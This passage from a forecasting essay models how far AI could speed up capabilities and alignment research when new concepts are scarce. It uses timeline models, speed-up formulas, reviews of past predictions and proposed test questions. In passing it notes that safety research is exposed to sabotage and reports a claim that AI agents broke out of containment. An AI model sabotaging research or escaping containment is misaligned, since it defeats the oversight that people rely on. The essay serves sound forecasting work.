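Carlsmith discusses ways for AI systems to help people evaluate work, such as breaking an argument into small parts or having models debate it. He doubts that such methods would let ordinary crowd workers judge new research in string theory. But the task here is easier than judging superhuman work, since an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts. He adds that automated researchers could run experiments on these methods, and could study models' internals to learn when to trust them. Combinatorial novelty might therefore reduce the problem of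 recognition, even if it never produced the missing concepts.

### A forecast by research area

Jan Wehner's January 2026 forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, rates the two obstacles separately. The overall score is a weighted average of seven factors, three of which appear below. A higher number always means the area is easier to speed up, so a 10 for insight would mean the work is routine engineering.

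| Research area | Insight (weight 1.5) | Feedback (weight 2.5) | Computing power (weight 2.5) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | 7.50 | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | 6.23 | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | 8.86 | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | 6.75 | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 7.56 | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
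| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 6.06 | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | 4.56 | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Initial training algorithms | 6.12 | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people evaluate AI) | 5.00 | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | 1.50 | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

On average, capabilities areas scored 1.24 points higher than safety areas. Quality of feedback contributes 1.18 points to that gap, and the need for insight 0.38. The remaining factors nearly cancel out, because safety research depends less on computing power but is more exposed to sabotage and gets less investment from companies. By these ratings, difficulty in recognizing good work holds safety research back about three times as much as difficulty in producing insights. This partly reflects Wehner's choice of weights, but with equal weights feedback would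 still matter almost twice as much as insight.

Alignment theory's score is low, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from theorists needing little computing power. Without that factor, the score would be 1.6. Theory could still advance quickly once models became good at it, because it wouldn't have to wait for chips or long experiments.

The feedback ratings may change. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may appear only during agent tasks that last for days, which would make each test slow. Capabilities researchers will face a similar problem, since measuring how well a model does week-long tasks is also slow. A reader's reply to Carlsmith suggests that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of effort on alignment would close the gap. Wehner's ratings are consistent with this, but they describe present conditions and can't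 show that the gap is permanent.

### A range for the transformational share

The two sides disagree mainly about how alignment researchers would need to spend their time. The table turns each view into a rough division of research time at human pace. For each part, it assumes the same need for new concepts under both views. These figures are judgments, and only the one for measurable post-training work has much direct evidence.

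| Part of alignment research | Share of time, step-by-step view | Share of time, missing-concepts view | Fraction of that time that needs transformational novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable post-training work | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Interpretability | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Evaluation design | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Conceptual work | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| **Transformational share** | **11%** | **39%** | |

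Giving the step-by-step view two-thirds of the weight puts the best guess for the share at 20%, four times the figure for capabilities research. The fraction for conceptual work is the least certain entry. Lowering it to 10% on the step-by-step view gives a share of about 5%, and raising it to 90% on the missing-concepts view gives almost 60%. A reasonable range is therefore 5% to 60%.

The range applies to the research needed to align successive systems up to superintelligence. A forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's argument should use the lower part of the range for an alignment MVP alone. In either case, the share excludes any delay while people work out whether an idea is right. That delay needs its own estimate because it could slow alignment research even if models produced every concept the research needed.

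## Putting the kind of novelty into a timeline model

The best guesses for the transformational share are 5% for capabilities research and 20% for alignment research. To turn these estimates into dates, a forecaster needs a model that links the kinds of work in a research program to how fast the program moves. The leading timeline models have no term for transformational novelty, but some of their parameters depend on it.

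### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model divides research skill into coding, which determines how fast a company can carry out experiments, and research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that would follow an Automated Coder, match the best human researcher's taste, and make human researchers obsolete.

In the model, taste is a multiplier on the value of each experiment, and the median researcher has a taste of 1. A second parameter, the slope, measures how fast AI taste rises as effective compute grows. (Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software.) In August 2026, the AI Futures Project gave these median estimates:

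| Forecaster | Research taste slope | Taste of a top researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2.3, up from 2.1 | 4, up from 3.7 |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 |

The slope is the AI Futures Project's biggest source of disagreement about how fast progress would go once AI had automated coding. Lifland raised his estimates because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in taste in preliminary results on P-Zero's tasks, which are all verifiable.

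A new concept would enter this model as an unusually valuable experiment, so the ability to produce new concepts is part of taste. But the model multiplies taste by the rate of experiments, so a team with median taste can match a team with a taste of 4 by running four times as many experiments. Clark's essay gave little support for the similar claim that a large volume of recombination can substitute for a new concept. A forecaster who doubts that claim could cap AI taste at some human level. If the cap were the median, the Superhuman AI Researcher would never arrive in the model.

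The latest forecasts don't include such a stop. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. One of their methods extends the recent rise in AI systems' taste in a straight line and gives July or September 2027, depending on how it handles uncertainty. This assumes that the taste AI systems still lack is like the taste they have recently gained. If the best researchers stand out because they sometimes change a field's concepts, progress could slow before AI systems reach their level.

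Other modeling choices can matter as much as novelty. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has no separate term for taste, yet its date is about five years later than those in the November forecasts. It also criticizes the February version of the AI Futures Model, in which changing one assumption about how quickly AI systems progress to longer tasks could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August version relies less on that assumption because it also extrapolates coding speed and company revenue.

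### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought ask whether automated research could keep accelerating without more chips. Their models build on an equation from growth economics, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes as:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is research labor, and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find.

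Once AI systems do all the research, labor equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency, or *L* = *CA*. Substituting this gives d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*). If compute is fixed, the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises over time when *λ* is greater than *β*. Researchers usually express this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

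In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate *r* at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They expect full automation to initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

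Transformational novelty affects *r* because new ideas are harder to find in a field that has nearly used up its conceptual space, until someone changes that space. Forecasters estimate *r* from the record of human research, which includes whatever transformational ideas people had. If automated researchers could not produce such ideas, the estimate would be too high for them. At the median of 1.2, losing just over a sixth of the past doublings would bring *r* below 1. Ho and colleagues attribute 20% of the gains to the transformer, so losing those gains would be enough. That matters here only if the transformer counts as transformational, and the answers to the four questions suggested that it was combinatorial.

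*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) includes "novel paradigms in AI" among the software advances that could drive such an explosion. The argument therefore allows for progress beyond the present paradigm, but to the extent that it relies on new paradigms, it assumes that automated researchers can find them.

A timeline model can represent bottlenecks with a function that combines labor *L* and compute *K*. With equal weights, the pace of progress is (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*). A lower *ρ* means that one input is a worse substitute for the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with *ρ* = −0.2. If compute stays at 1, a thousand times more labor makes progress about 10 times as fast, and even unlimited labor makes it only (½)^(−5), or 32, times as fast.

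### Making the share explicit

A simpler model can include the transformational share directly. Take a research program that people would need *T* years to complete, with a fraction *s* of that time spent on transformational work. AI makes the transformational work *b* times as fast and the other work *a* times as fast. The program then takes (1 − *s*)*T*/*a* years for the other work and *sT*/*b* years for the transformational work. Dividing *T* by the total gives:

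Speed-up = 1/((1 − *s*)/*a* + *s*/*b*)

This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The table applies it to research with *a* = 20. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a fully automated research program.

| Transformational share *s* | Speed-up on transformational work *b* | Total speed-up | Time for ten years' work |
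|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 6.9 | 1.45 years |
| 40% | 1 | 2.3 | 4.3 years |
| 10% | 3 | 12.8 | 0.8 years |
| 40% | 3 | 6.1 | 1.6 years |

With the best guesses of 5% and 20%, and *b* = 1, the speed-ups are 10.3 for capabilities research and 4.2 for alignment research.

If *b* stays at 1, the total cannot exceed 1/*s*, however fast the other work becomes. When *s* is 40%, raising *a* from 20 to 1,000 increases the total only from 2.3 to 2.5. Forecasters of such a field should therefore put most of their effort into estimating *s* and *b*.

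People could raise *b* even if AI never produced a new concept. When AI takes over 90% of the work, the people who did it can move to the remaining 10%, which would then have ten times as many researchers. If progress grows with the square root of their number (*λ* = 0.5), *b* rises to about 3.2. If 40% of the work remains instead, it would have only 2.5 times as many researchers, and *b* rises to about 1.6. Both figures are optimistic, since a good engineer may not be good at forming new concepts.

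### What the present acceleration reveals

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research now. Lifland and colleagues report its central estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

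Even an exact figure of 1.7 would barely constrain *b*. If transformational work has a 5% share and AI doesn't help with it, the formula gives 1.7 when *a* is 1.77. If AI helps equally with everything, *a* and *b* are both 1.7. When *a* later reaches 20, the total speed-up is about 10 if *b* is still 1, and 20 if *b* is also 20.

Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. For the acceleration to compound that long, AI would have to speed up transformational work too.

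Current estimates of *a* are also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic has probably increased its experimental compute faster than usual, because a company has good reason to give researchers more compute when they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, experimental compute at twice its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

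Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best models rather than GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to people working only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. The full effect of AI is probably larger, because the comparison was with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI.

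### The gap between capabilities and alignment

If capabilities research has a transformational share of 10% and alignment research has 40%, as in the first two rows of the table, capabilities researchers finish ten years' work in 1.45 years. Alignment researchers finish 3.4 years' work in that time, 6.6 years' work less than if both fields had sped up equally. With the best guesses of 5% and 20%, alignment researchers finish about four years' work while capabilities researchers finish ten.

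Faster routine work would widen this gap. As *a* grows without limit, the speed-ups approach 10 for capabilities research and 2.5 for alignment research, and the ratio between them rises from three to four. Moving people to the transformational work also widens the gap. If the moves described above raise *b* to 3.2 in capabilities research and 1.6 in alignment research, the speed-ups are 13.1 and 3.5.

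If *b* rises in both fields, the relative gap between them narrows. At *b* = 3, the speed-up in capabilities research is only about twice that in alignment research. But *b* might rise first in capabilities research, where results are easier to check. If it reached 3 there and stayed at 1 in alignment research, the speed-ups would be 12.8 and 2.3.

*TASTE*, a benchmark of judgment about AI safety proposals, gives a reason to expect this order. Researchers can easily build tests of taste for work with clear measurements, and developers will then train models to do well on them. Tests of taste for work that is hard to verify must rely on human judgment, and people often disagree. Anthropic therefore built the benchmark from cases where experienced safety researchers agreed. This makes the scores more reliable but excludes disputed proposals, which may include the most original ones.

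Four changes could close the gap:

- AI could become better at transformational work in alignment specifically. To match a speed-up of 6.9 with a share of 40%, alignment research would need a *b* of about 3.5 while capabilities research stayed at 1.
- Researchers could reduce the share by turning conceptual problems into measurable ones, provided that the measurements capture what matters.
- Alignment researchers could start earlier. In the first example they would need a lead of 2.85 years to finish at the same time.
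- Companies or governments could slow capabilities research to about a third of the speed it would otherwise reach.

The formula leaves out the delay while people work out which ideas are right. A one-year delay would raise the time needed for ten years' worth of alignment work from 4.3 years to 5.3. The comparison also assumes that both fields have the same amount of work to do. If aligning the next system takes only three years' work at human pace, alignment researchers would finish in 1.3 years, slightly before capabilities researchers finish their ten years' work.

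### When a field is waiting for one breakthrough

The share formula assumes that transformational work takes up time steadily. This is reasonable if a field needs many small conceptual changes, since those that arrive early and those that arrive late average out. It poorly describes a field that lacks one or two specific ideas, such as the new paradigm that Sutskever and LeCun think AI needs.

In that case, it is better to treat breakthroughs as random events with an average rate of *μ* per year. The chance that a breakthrough arrives within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*μt*). At one breakthrough per decade, the chance is 18% within two years and 39% within five. If AI triples the rate, the chances rise to 45% and 78%. A field that needs two breakthroughs in sequence, each at the slower rate, has a 9% chance of getting both within five years.

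This model produces a range of dates with a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that full automation needs one breakthrough, which arrives at the slower rate, and expects everything else to take less than three years. The chance of full automation within three years is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 78%. It rises to only 89% within ten years. A forecast that gives only the median date would leave out the 11% chance that full automation takes more than ten years.

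The model's weak point is *μ*, because a field that has not yet had its first breakthrough of a certain kind has no record of how often such breakthroughs arrive. Forecasters can estimate *μ* from the history of neighboring fields, but should then try several rates instead of one.

### When recombination can partly substitute

Both models so far assume that nothing can replace a new concept. In some fields, many small improvements may achieve the same result with more total work. Let *m* be the amount of ordinary work needed to replace one unit of transformational work. The replacement saves time whenever *m* is less than *a*/*b*. With *a* = 20 and *b* = 1, recombination is faster as long as it takes less than 20 times as much work.

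If *m* is 10 and researchers can replace half of a 40% share, the program takes 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.33 of its original time. The speed-up is then 3.0 instead of 2.3. If they can replace all of it, the speed-up is 4.3 and no longer has a ceiling, because further increases in *a* speed up the whole program.

The function that Forethought uses for labor and compute gives a smoother version:

Speed-up = ((1 − *s*)*a*^*ρ* + *sb*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

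With *ρ* = −1, this is the share formula. As *ρ* rises toward zero, recombination becomes a better substitute and the result approaches *a*^(1−*s*) × *b*^*s*. This limit multiplies its inputs, as the AI Futures Model does, so more of one can always make up for less of the other. The table again uses *a* = 20 and *b* = 1.

| Ease of substitution | Share of 10% | Share of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| *ρ* = −1 (the share formula) | 6.9 | 2.3 |
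| *ρ* = −0.2 | 13.5 | 4.8 |
| *ρ* approaching 0 | 14.8 | 6.0 |

For a share of 40%, changing *ρ* from −1 to nearly zero matters about as much as raising *b* from 1 to 3. A forecaster who argues only about whether models can form new concepts therefore ignores an equally important assumption, the value of *ρ*.

Substitution is plausible where people can measure the result and don't care how they got it. For example, a training method that halves the compute bill is equally useful whether it came from one new concept or several small changes. Substitution is much less plausible where the concept defines the goal. No number of improvements to existing benchmarks would establish what it means for a system's goals to match what people value. The higher values of *ρ* therefore suit capabilities research better than conceptual alignment work, and using them only for capabilities research would widen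 the gap further.

### Updating on new evidence

Whether *b* will stay near 1 depends on whether models face a lasting barrier to transformational novelty. A forecaster can assign a probability to such a barrier and revise it with Bayes' rule. Someone who starts at 60% has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, in favor of a barrier. If new evidence is three times as likely without a barrier as with one, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1. The probability of a barrier is then 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

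To use the result, the forecaster should calculate a date for each possibility and keep both. Let *b* be 1 with a barrier and 3 without one. At a share of 40%, there is then a 33% chance that ten years' work takes 4.3 years and a 67% chance that it takes 1.6 years. The update reduces the average from 3.2 years to 2.5, or by about eight and a half months. At a share of 10%, it reduces the average by only about two months, so evidence about the barrier matters about four times as much for the field with the 40% share.

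Disputed classifications weaken the evidence. Suppose a batch of AI results has a 30% chance of including a transformational one if there is no barrier, and a 10% chance if there is one, since a barrier may allow occasional exceptions. If judges never made mistakes, finding such a result would be three times as likely without a barrier.

If the judges are right 80% of the time, they report a transformational result with a probability of 38% without a barrier (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 26% with one (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). Their report is only about 1.5 times likelier without a barrier, so it reduces a 60% belief in a barrier to 51% instead of 33%. Most of the positive reports under a barrier would be mistakes. The disputed code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture therefore justifies only a small update for now.

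Results from the same model may also not be independent evidence. Three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely without a barrier as with one, would reduce a 60% belief in a barrier to about 5%. But three proofs by one model may all depend on the same ability, in which case the second and third add much less than the first. Because companies announce mostly successes, the forecaster also has to estimate how likely the announcement was with a barrier and without one, rather than how likely the model was to succeed on a typical problem.

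### Compute and experiment time

Some research time goes on waiting for experiments, which a supply of new concepts doesn't eliminate. The formula can include this as a third part. If waiting takes up a fraction *e* of the time and speeds up by a factor of *c*, then:

Speed-up = 1/((1 − *s* − *e*)/*a* + *s*/*b* + *e*/*c*)

Suppose AI is equally good at every kind of idea in a field, with *a* and *b* both at 20, but people spend 10% of the time waiting for experiments that nobody can make faster. The speed-up is 6.9, the same as for a field with no waiting and a barrier on 10% of its work. An observer can't tell from the total speed-up alone which problem a field has, and would also need to know whether it lacks the computers to test its good ideas or lacks good ideas to test.

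When both problems are present, each affecting 10% of the time, the speed-up is 4.2. Removing either one raises it only to 6.9. A forecaster who has already lowered *a* to allow for limited compute should leave *e* at zero, because including both would count the same limit twice.

The size of the compute limit is uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if labor is a poor enough substitute for compute (*ρ* below zero), software progress can explode only under conditions that would also let a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes an estimate in which accounting for compute cuts the effective returns to research to about a third. That would reduce Davidson and Houlden's median for *r* from 1.2 to 0.4, the bottom of their range. Neither result rules out a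 large temporary speed-up, since progress can still become up to 32 times as fast in Forethought's example with a *ρ* of −0.2.

New ideas can loosen the limit without removing it. Lifland expects AI companies with vast amounts of labor to move toward research that needs fewer experiments, a shift the AI Futures Model leaves out. A better training method could also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

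Training time sets another limit. Ord calls the time it takes for one AI system to help build the next the "generation time", and shows that growth can't become infinitely fast within a finite period unless this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. If each generation took three months, a concept that arrived the day after a training run began might not be used until the next run, almost three months later. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August, which made the fastest scenarios less likely.

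Delays outside AI research may be longer still. Tadepalli points out that faster AI research doesn't guarantee that AI will soon surpass experts in every other field, because developers may lack the data to teach it those skills.

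## Checking the forecast against earlier ones and choosing what to watch

People have often predicted that AI would be unable to do a task because the task required new ideas. Enough of those predictions can now be checked to show how well this reasoning works. To score one, a forecaster needs its exact wording and date, because people tend to remember a version that suits them.

### Wyeth's claim of February 2025

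Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science, wrote in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (February 13, 2025) that language models had proved no theorem anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thought that language models lacked some mental functions, probably including the ability to keep learning from few examples, and guessed that adding these functions would take decades.

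The claim about insights, read strictly, may already have been false. FunSearch had found its record cap set in 2023, though Wyeth might have called that a narrow system too. In the comments, Abram Demski told a secondhand story about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a fix that worked, and the chemist couldn't find the idea anywhere online. Wyeth found such examples weak, because models suggest many ideas and people may report only the ones that worked.

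Demski asked other readers for better examples. One early answer was an immunologist's account of a model's ideas about exhausted immune cells, which only a specialist could judge. By July 2026 the list included results that mathematicians could check, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

In autumn 2025 Wyeth gave four reasons for discounting reports that a model had proved an important conjecture. At least one had applied to every report so far:

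- The model had only written code to check cases or improve a bound.
- An expert had worked with the model for so long that it was unclear which of them was leading.
- The result wasn't new, or people immediately improved it or proved it independently.
- Nobody seemed to care about the result.

Only the third could apply to the unit distance result of May 2026, because Will Sawin soon improved the exponent. But his improvement built on the model's idea, so it is hardly a reason to discount the result.

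Wyeth had also said that a correct and reasonably interesting paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics, with a model as its main contributor, would "completely change my mind". The unit distance result met that standard 15 months after the post. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth as writing that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

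Wyeth's claim was close to right as a description of early 2025. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much discovery has accelerated, quotes a similar remark by Dwarkesh Patel from April 2025. Wyeth's mistake was to infer that the situation would last for decades. He had partly corrected this by mid-2025, when he put the chance of human-level general AI within a few years below 50% but high enough to change his research plans.

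### Todd's review of the forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. By his account, it happened in September 2026 with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

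Todd gives two reasons for the 7%. He didn't expect models to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a larger gap between such problems, which have known answers, and "genuinely novel insights". Only the second concerns novelty. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. So some of his error on famous problems came from underestimating AI progress in general, which a forecaster with no theory of novelty would also have done.

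One surprise wouldn't discredit Todd's method, since about one in 14 events with a 7% chance should happen. The researchers' median was off by 28 years in the same direction, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. But the two errors aren't independent evidence, because both forecasts were wrong about the same few months of mathematics.

Todd's review doesn't justify moving every forecast date earlier. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's median forecast for AI revenue may turn out too high. Some people have also been too optimistic about mathematics. METR quotes Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician who in August 2026 expected at least a million proved conjectures by the end of the year. For comparison, Aaronson counts 372 papers in OpenAI's October release.

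### Which premise failed

Forecasters who relied on novelty expected famous problems to need insights that models could not supply. Models seem to have solved several of these problems mostly with existing ideas. The forecasters therefore probably overestimated how often such problems need new concepts, but they may still be right that models cannot produce new concepts. In the timeline model, this is a reason to lower the transformational share for problems people can already state and to leave *b*, the speed-up on transformational work, roughly unchanged.

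Predictions about posing problems and forming concepts are harder to score because they rarely include a date or a threshold. For example, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicts in its title a long dispute over whether language models can make scientific discoveries, which would come true if even one critic kept objecting.

Even a category that sounds exact can be hard to apply. In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models had solved the most famous problems almost entirely by finding counterexamples. But he also showed that the term "counterexample" is imprecise. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes the claim that there are arbitrarily large exceptions, yet nobody would call the theorem a counterexample.

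Gowers also argued that models could not yet be better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because, given their speed, they would then have produced far more results. OpenAI's October release, eight weeks later, included major proofs as well as counterexamples. Gowers had warned that the post might soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August.

A shortage of new concepts doesn't explain all the areas where AI has had little effect. METR looked for changes in the rate of discovery around January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, had six in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Mathematics seemed to speed up somewhat, but seven measures of algorithmic efficiency showed no clear acceleration. Most of these seven have objective scores that are easy to obtain, and small improvements to them rarely need a new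 concept, so under the novelty argument they should have improved rapidly. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI in these areas, or that companies may be keeping their discoveries secret.

### Moving the line

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about skeptics who play a "neverending shell game". He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Now that AI has done such things, some people say nobody ever doubted it would, and name something else to wait for.

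Some skeptics can reply that their claim was always about concepts, which is fair if it matches what they wrote at the time. This reply would not defend Wyeth's post, which counted theorems as well as insights. But it is fair for Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote before models solved the famous problems that producing new mathematical concepts would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence. When a reader later asked whether solutions to two Erdős problems had changed this view, Benson-Tilsen answered "very little" and explained that inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting is a narrower achievement than proving something new.

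In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) defends moving the goalposts, on the grounds that people decide what mathematics is worth. If someone invented alchemy, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold. This is a good defense of changing what one values, but it doesn't let a forecaster change what an old prediction meant. A new question about whether a model has produced an "important" concept could also change its meaning before the deadline, if mathematicians come to value concepts differently as proofs become easier to produce.

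Notes made at the time help when checking a forecast against earlier ones. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) wrote a "time capsule" in October, expecting people to claim later that the outcome had been obvious. It records that AI makes the blogger about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours.

### Concepts that other people adopt

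Benson-Tilsen also said it would be surprising if mathematicians took many concepts directly from models' reasoning and used them in further theory. This would be a better sign than a new definition alone, because a short script can produce definitions. It could print every statement of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". With 100 properties, that gives 9,900 definitions, and a few might be new and useful.

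Adoption shows that people found a concept worth using, but they, rather than the model, may have selected it. If a mathematician picks one good definition from a model's list of 10,000, much of the credit belongs to the mathematician. A fair test would therefore require the model to have singled out the concept, for instance by using it in a proof. Benson-Tilsen also cautions that some concepts of this sort may be reachable without much general intelligence.

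### Five questions for the next two years

The questions below are specific enough to settle. Two of them use records that METR collected. One covers the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, which METR scores as 101 entries. Thirteen of these have solutions dated from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. The other covers the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The five contributions credited to AI systems account for a fairly small share of the progress.

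| Question | Deadline | Judge | Threshold for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do other researchers adopt a concept that a model first defined? | End of 2028 | Three mathematicians with no ties to AI companies | 20 papers from at least ten groups with no authors in common |
| Do researchers take up questions that models pose? | End of 2028 | Editors who don't know which questions came from models | At least half as many as for people's questions, with 100 of each |
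| Does AI solve most of Green's list with existing concepts? | End of 2027 | Green for the solutions, three specialists for the novelty | 44 of the 88 remaining entries, with new concepts in at most four |
| Does AI drive progress in the nanoGPT speedrun? | End of 2027 | The contest's public log | At least half of the reduction in training time from now on, in logarithms |
| Does a model define something that alignment researchers could not? | End of 2028 | Two researchers who think central concepts are missing, two who don't, and one whom both pairs accept | Four of the five prefer it to every human definition |

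**Adopted concepts.** Models sometimes borrow ideas without credit, so the judges should search for earlier definitions. They should also exclude papers by the model's developer. The new code in the unique games proof is an obvious candidate. Others may come from the definitions that remain in the Riemann proof, which Anthropic has cut from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

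Suppose a "yes" has a 40% chance if models face no lasting barrier to transformational novelty and a 5% chance if they do. A forecaster who starts with a 60% belief in a barrier should lower it to 16% after a "yes" but raise it only to 70% after a "no". The "no" has less effect because good concepts often spread slowly. Forecasters can check whether 40% is reasonable by counting how many concepts that people introduced in the same months reach the threshold.

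**Questions that models pose.** This tests research taste. Editors would publish the 200 questions from models and people together, without naming who posed each one, and later count the questions on which at least two unconnected groups had written papers. If researchers take up 20% of the human questions, models equally good at posing questions would pass about 99% of the time, and models a quarter as good would pass less than 10% of the time. If the models pass, a forecaster who had capped AI taste at the level of the median researcher should remove the cap. If they fail, the forecaster would have a reason to keep it and expect people to continue choosing the problems.

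**Green's list.** At the old rate, people would solve about four of the remaining problems in two years. If models solve most of the list and rarely need new concepts to do it, that would strengthen the evidence that experts overestimate how often they need new concepts. The forecaster could then reasonably halve the transformational share for capabilities research from 5% to 2.5%. If AI makes other work 20 times as fast and doesn't speed up transformational work, this raises the speed-up from 10.3 to 13.6. If models solve most of the list but often need new concepts, the forecaster should leave the share alone and raise *b*. If they solve few problems, and their failures are mostly on problems where specialists say a concept is missing, doubling the share to 10% would reduce the speed-up to 6.9.

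**The nanoGPT speedrun.** The answer mainly affects the estimate of *a*, the speed-up on ordinary work. A "no" might justify halving *a* from 20 to 10, which would lower the speed-up in capabilities research from 10.3 to 6.9 even if views of novelty stayed the same. Both changes should be smaller if contestants don't disclose their AI use, or if the leading companies have much better unpublished methods. A "yes" would support keeping *a* at 20.

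**Alignment concepts.** The judges should agree now on a list of concepts that nobody has defined well, such as counterlogicals or what it means for a system's goals to refer to what people value. Requiring four votes out of five for a "yes" would ensure support from both sides of the dispute. A "yes" might justify raising *b* from 1 to 3 for alignment research, which would increase its speed-up from 4.2 to 9.4 at a transformational share of 20%. After a "no", the forecaster should keep *b* near 1 but read the rejected definitions. If the judges split according to their original views, the obstacle may be recognizing a good concept, and the forecaster should instead lengthen the separate delay for recognition.
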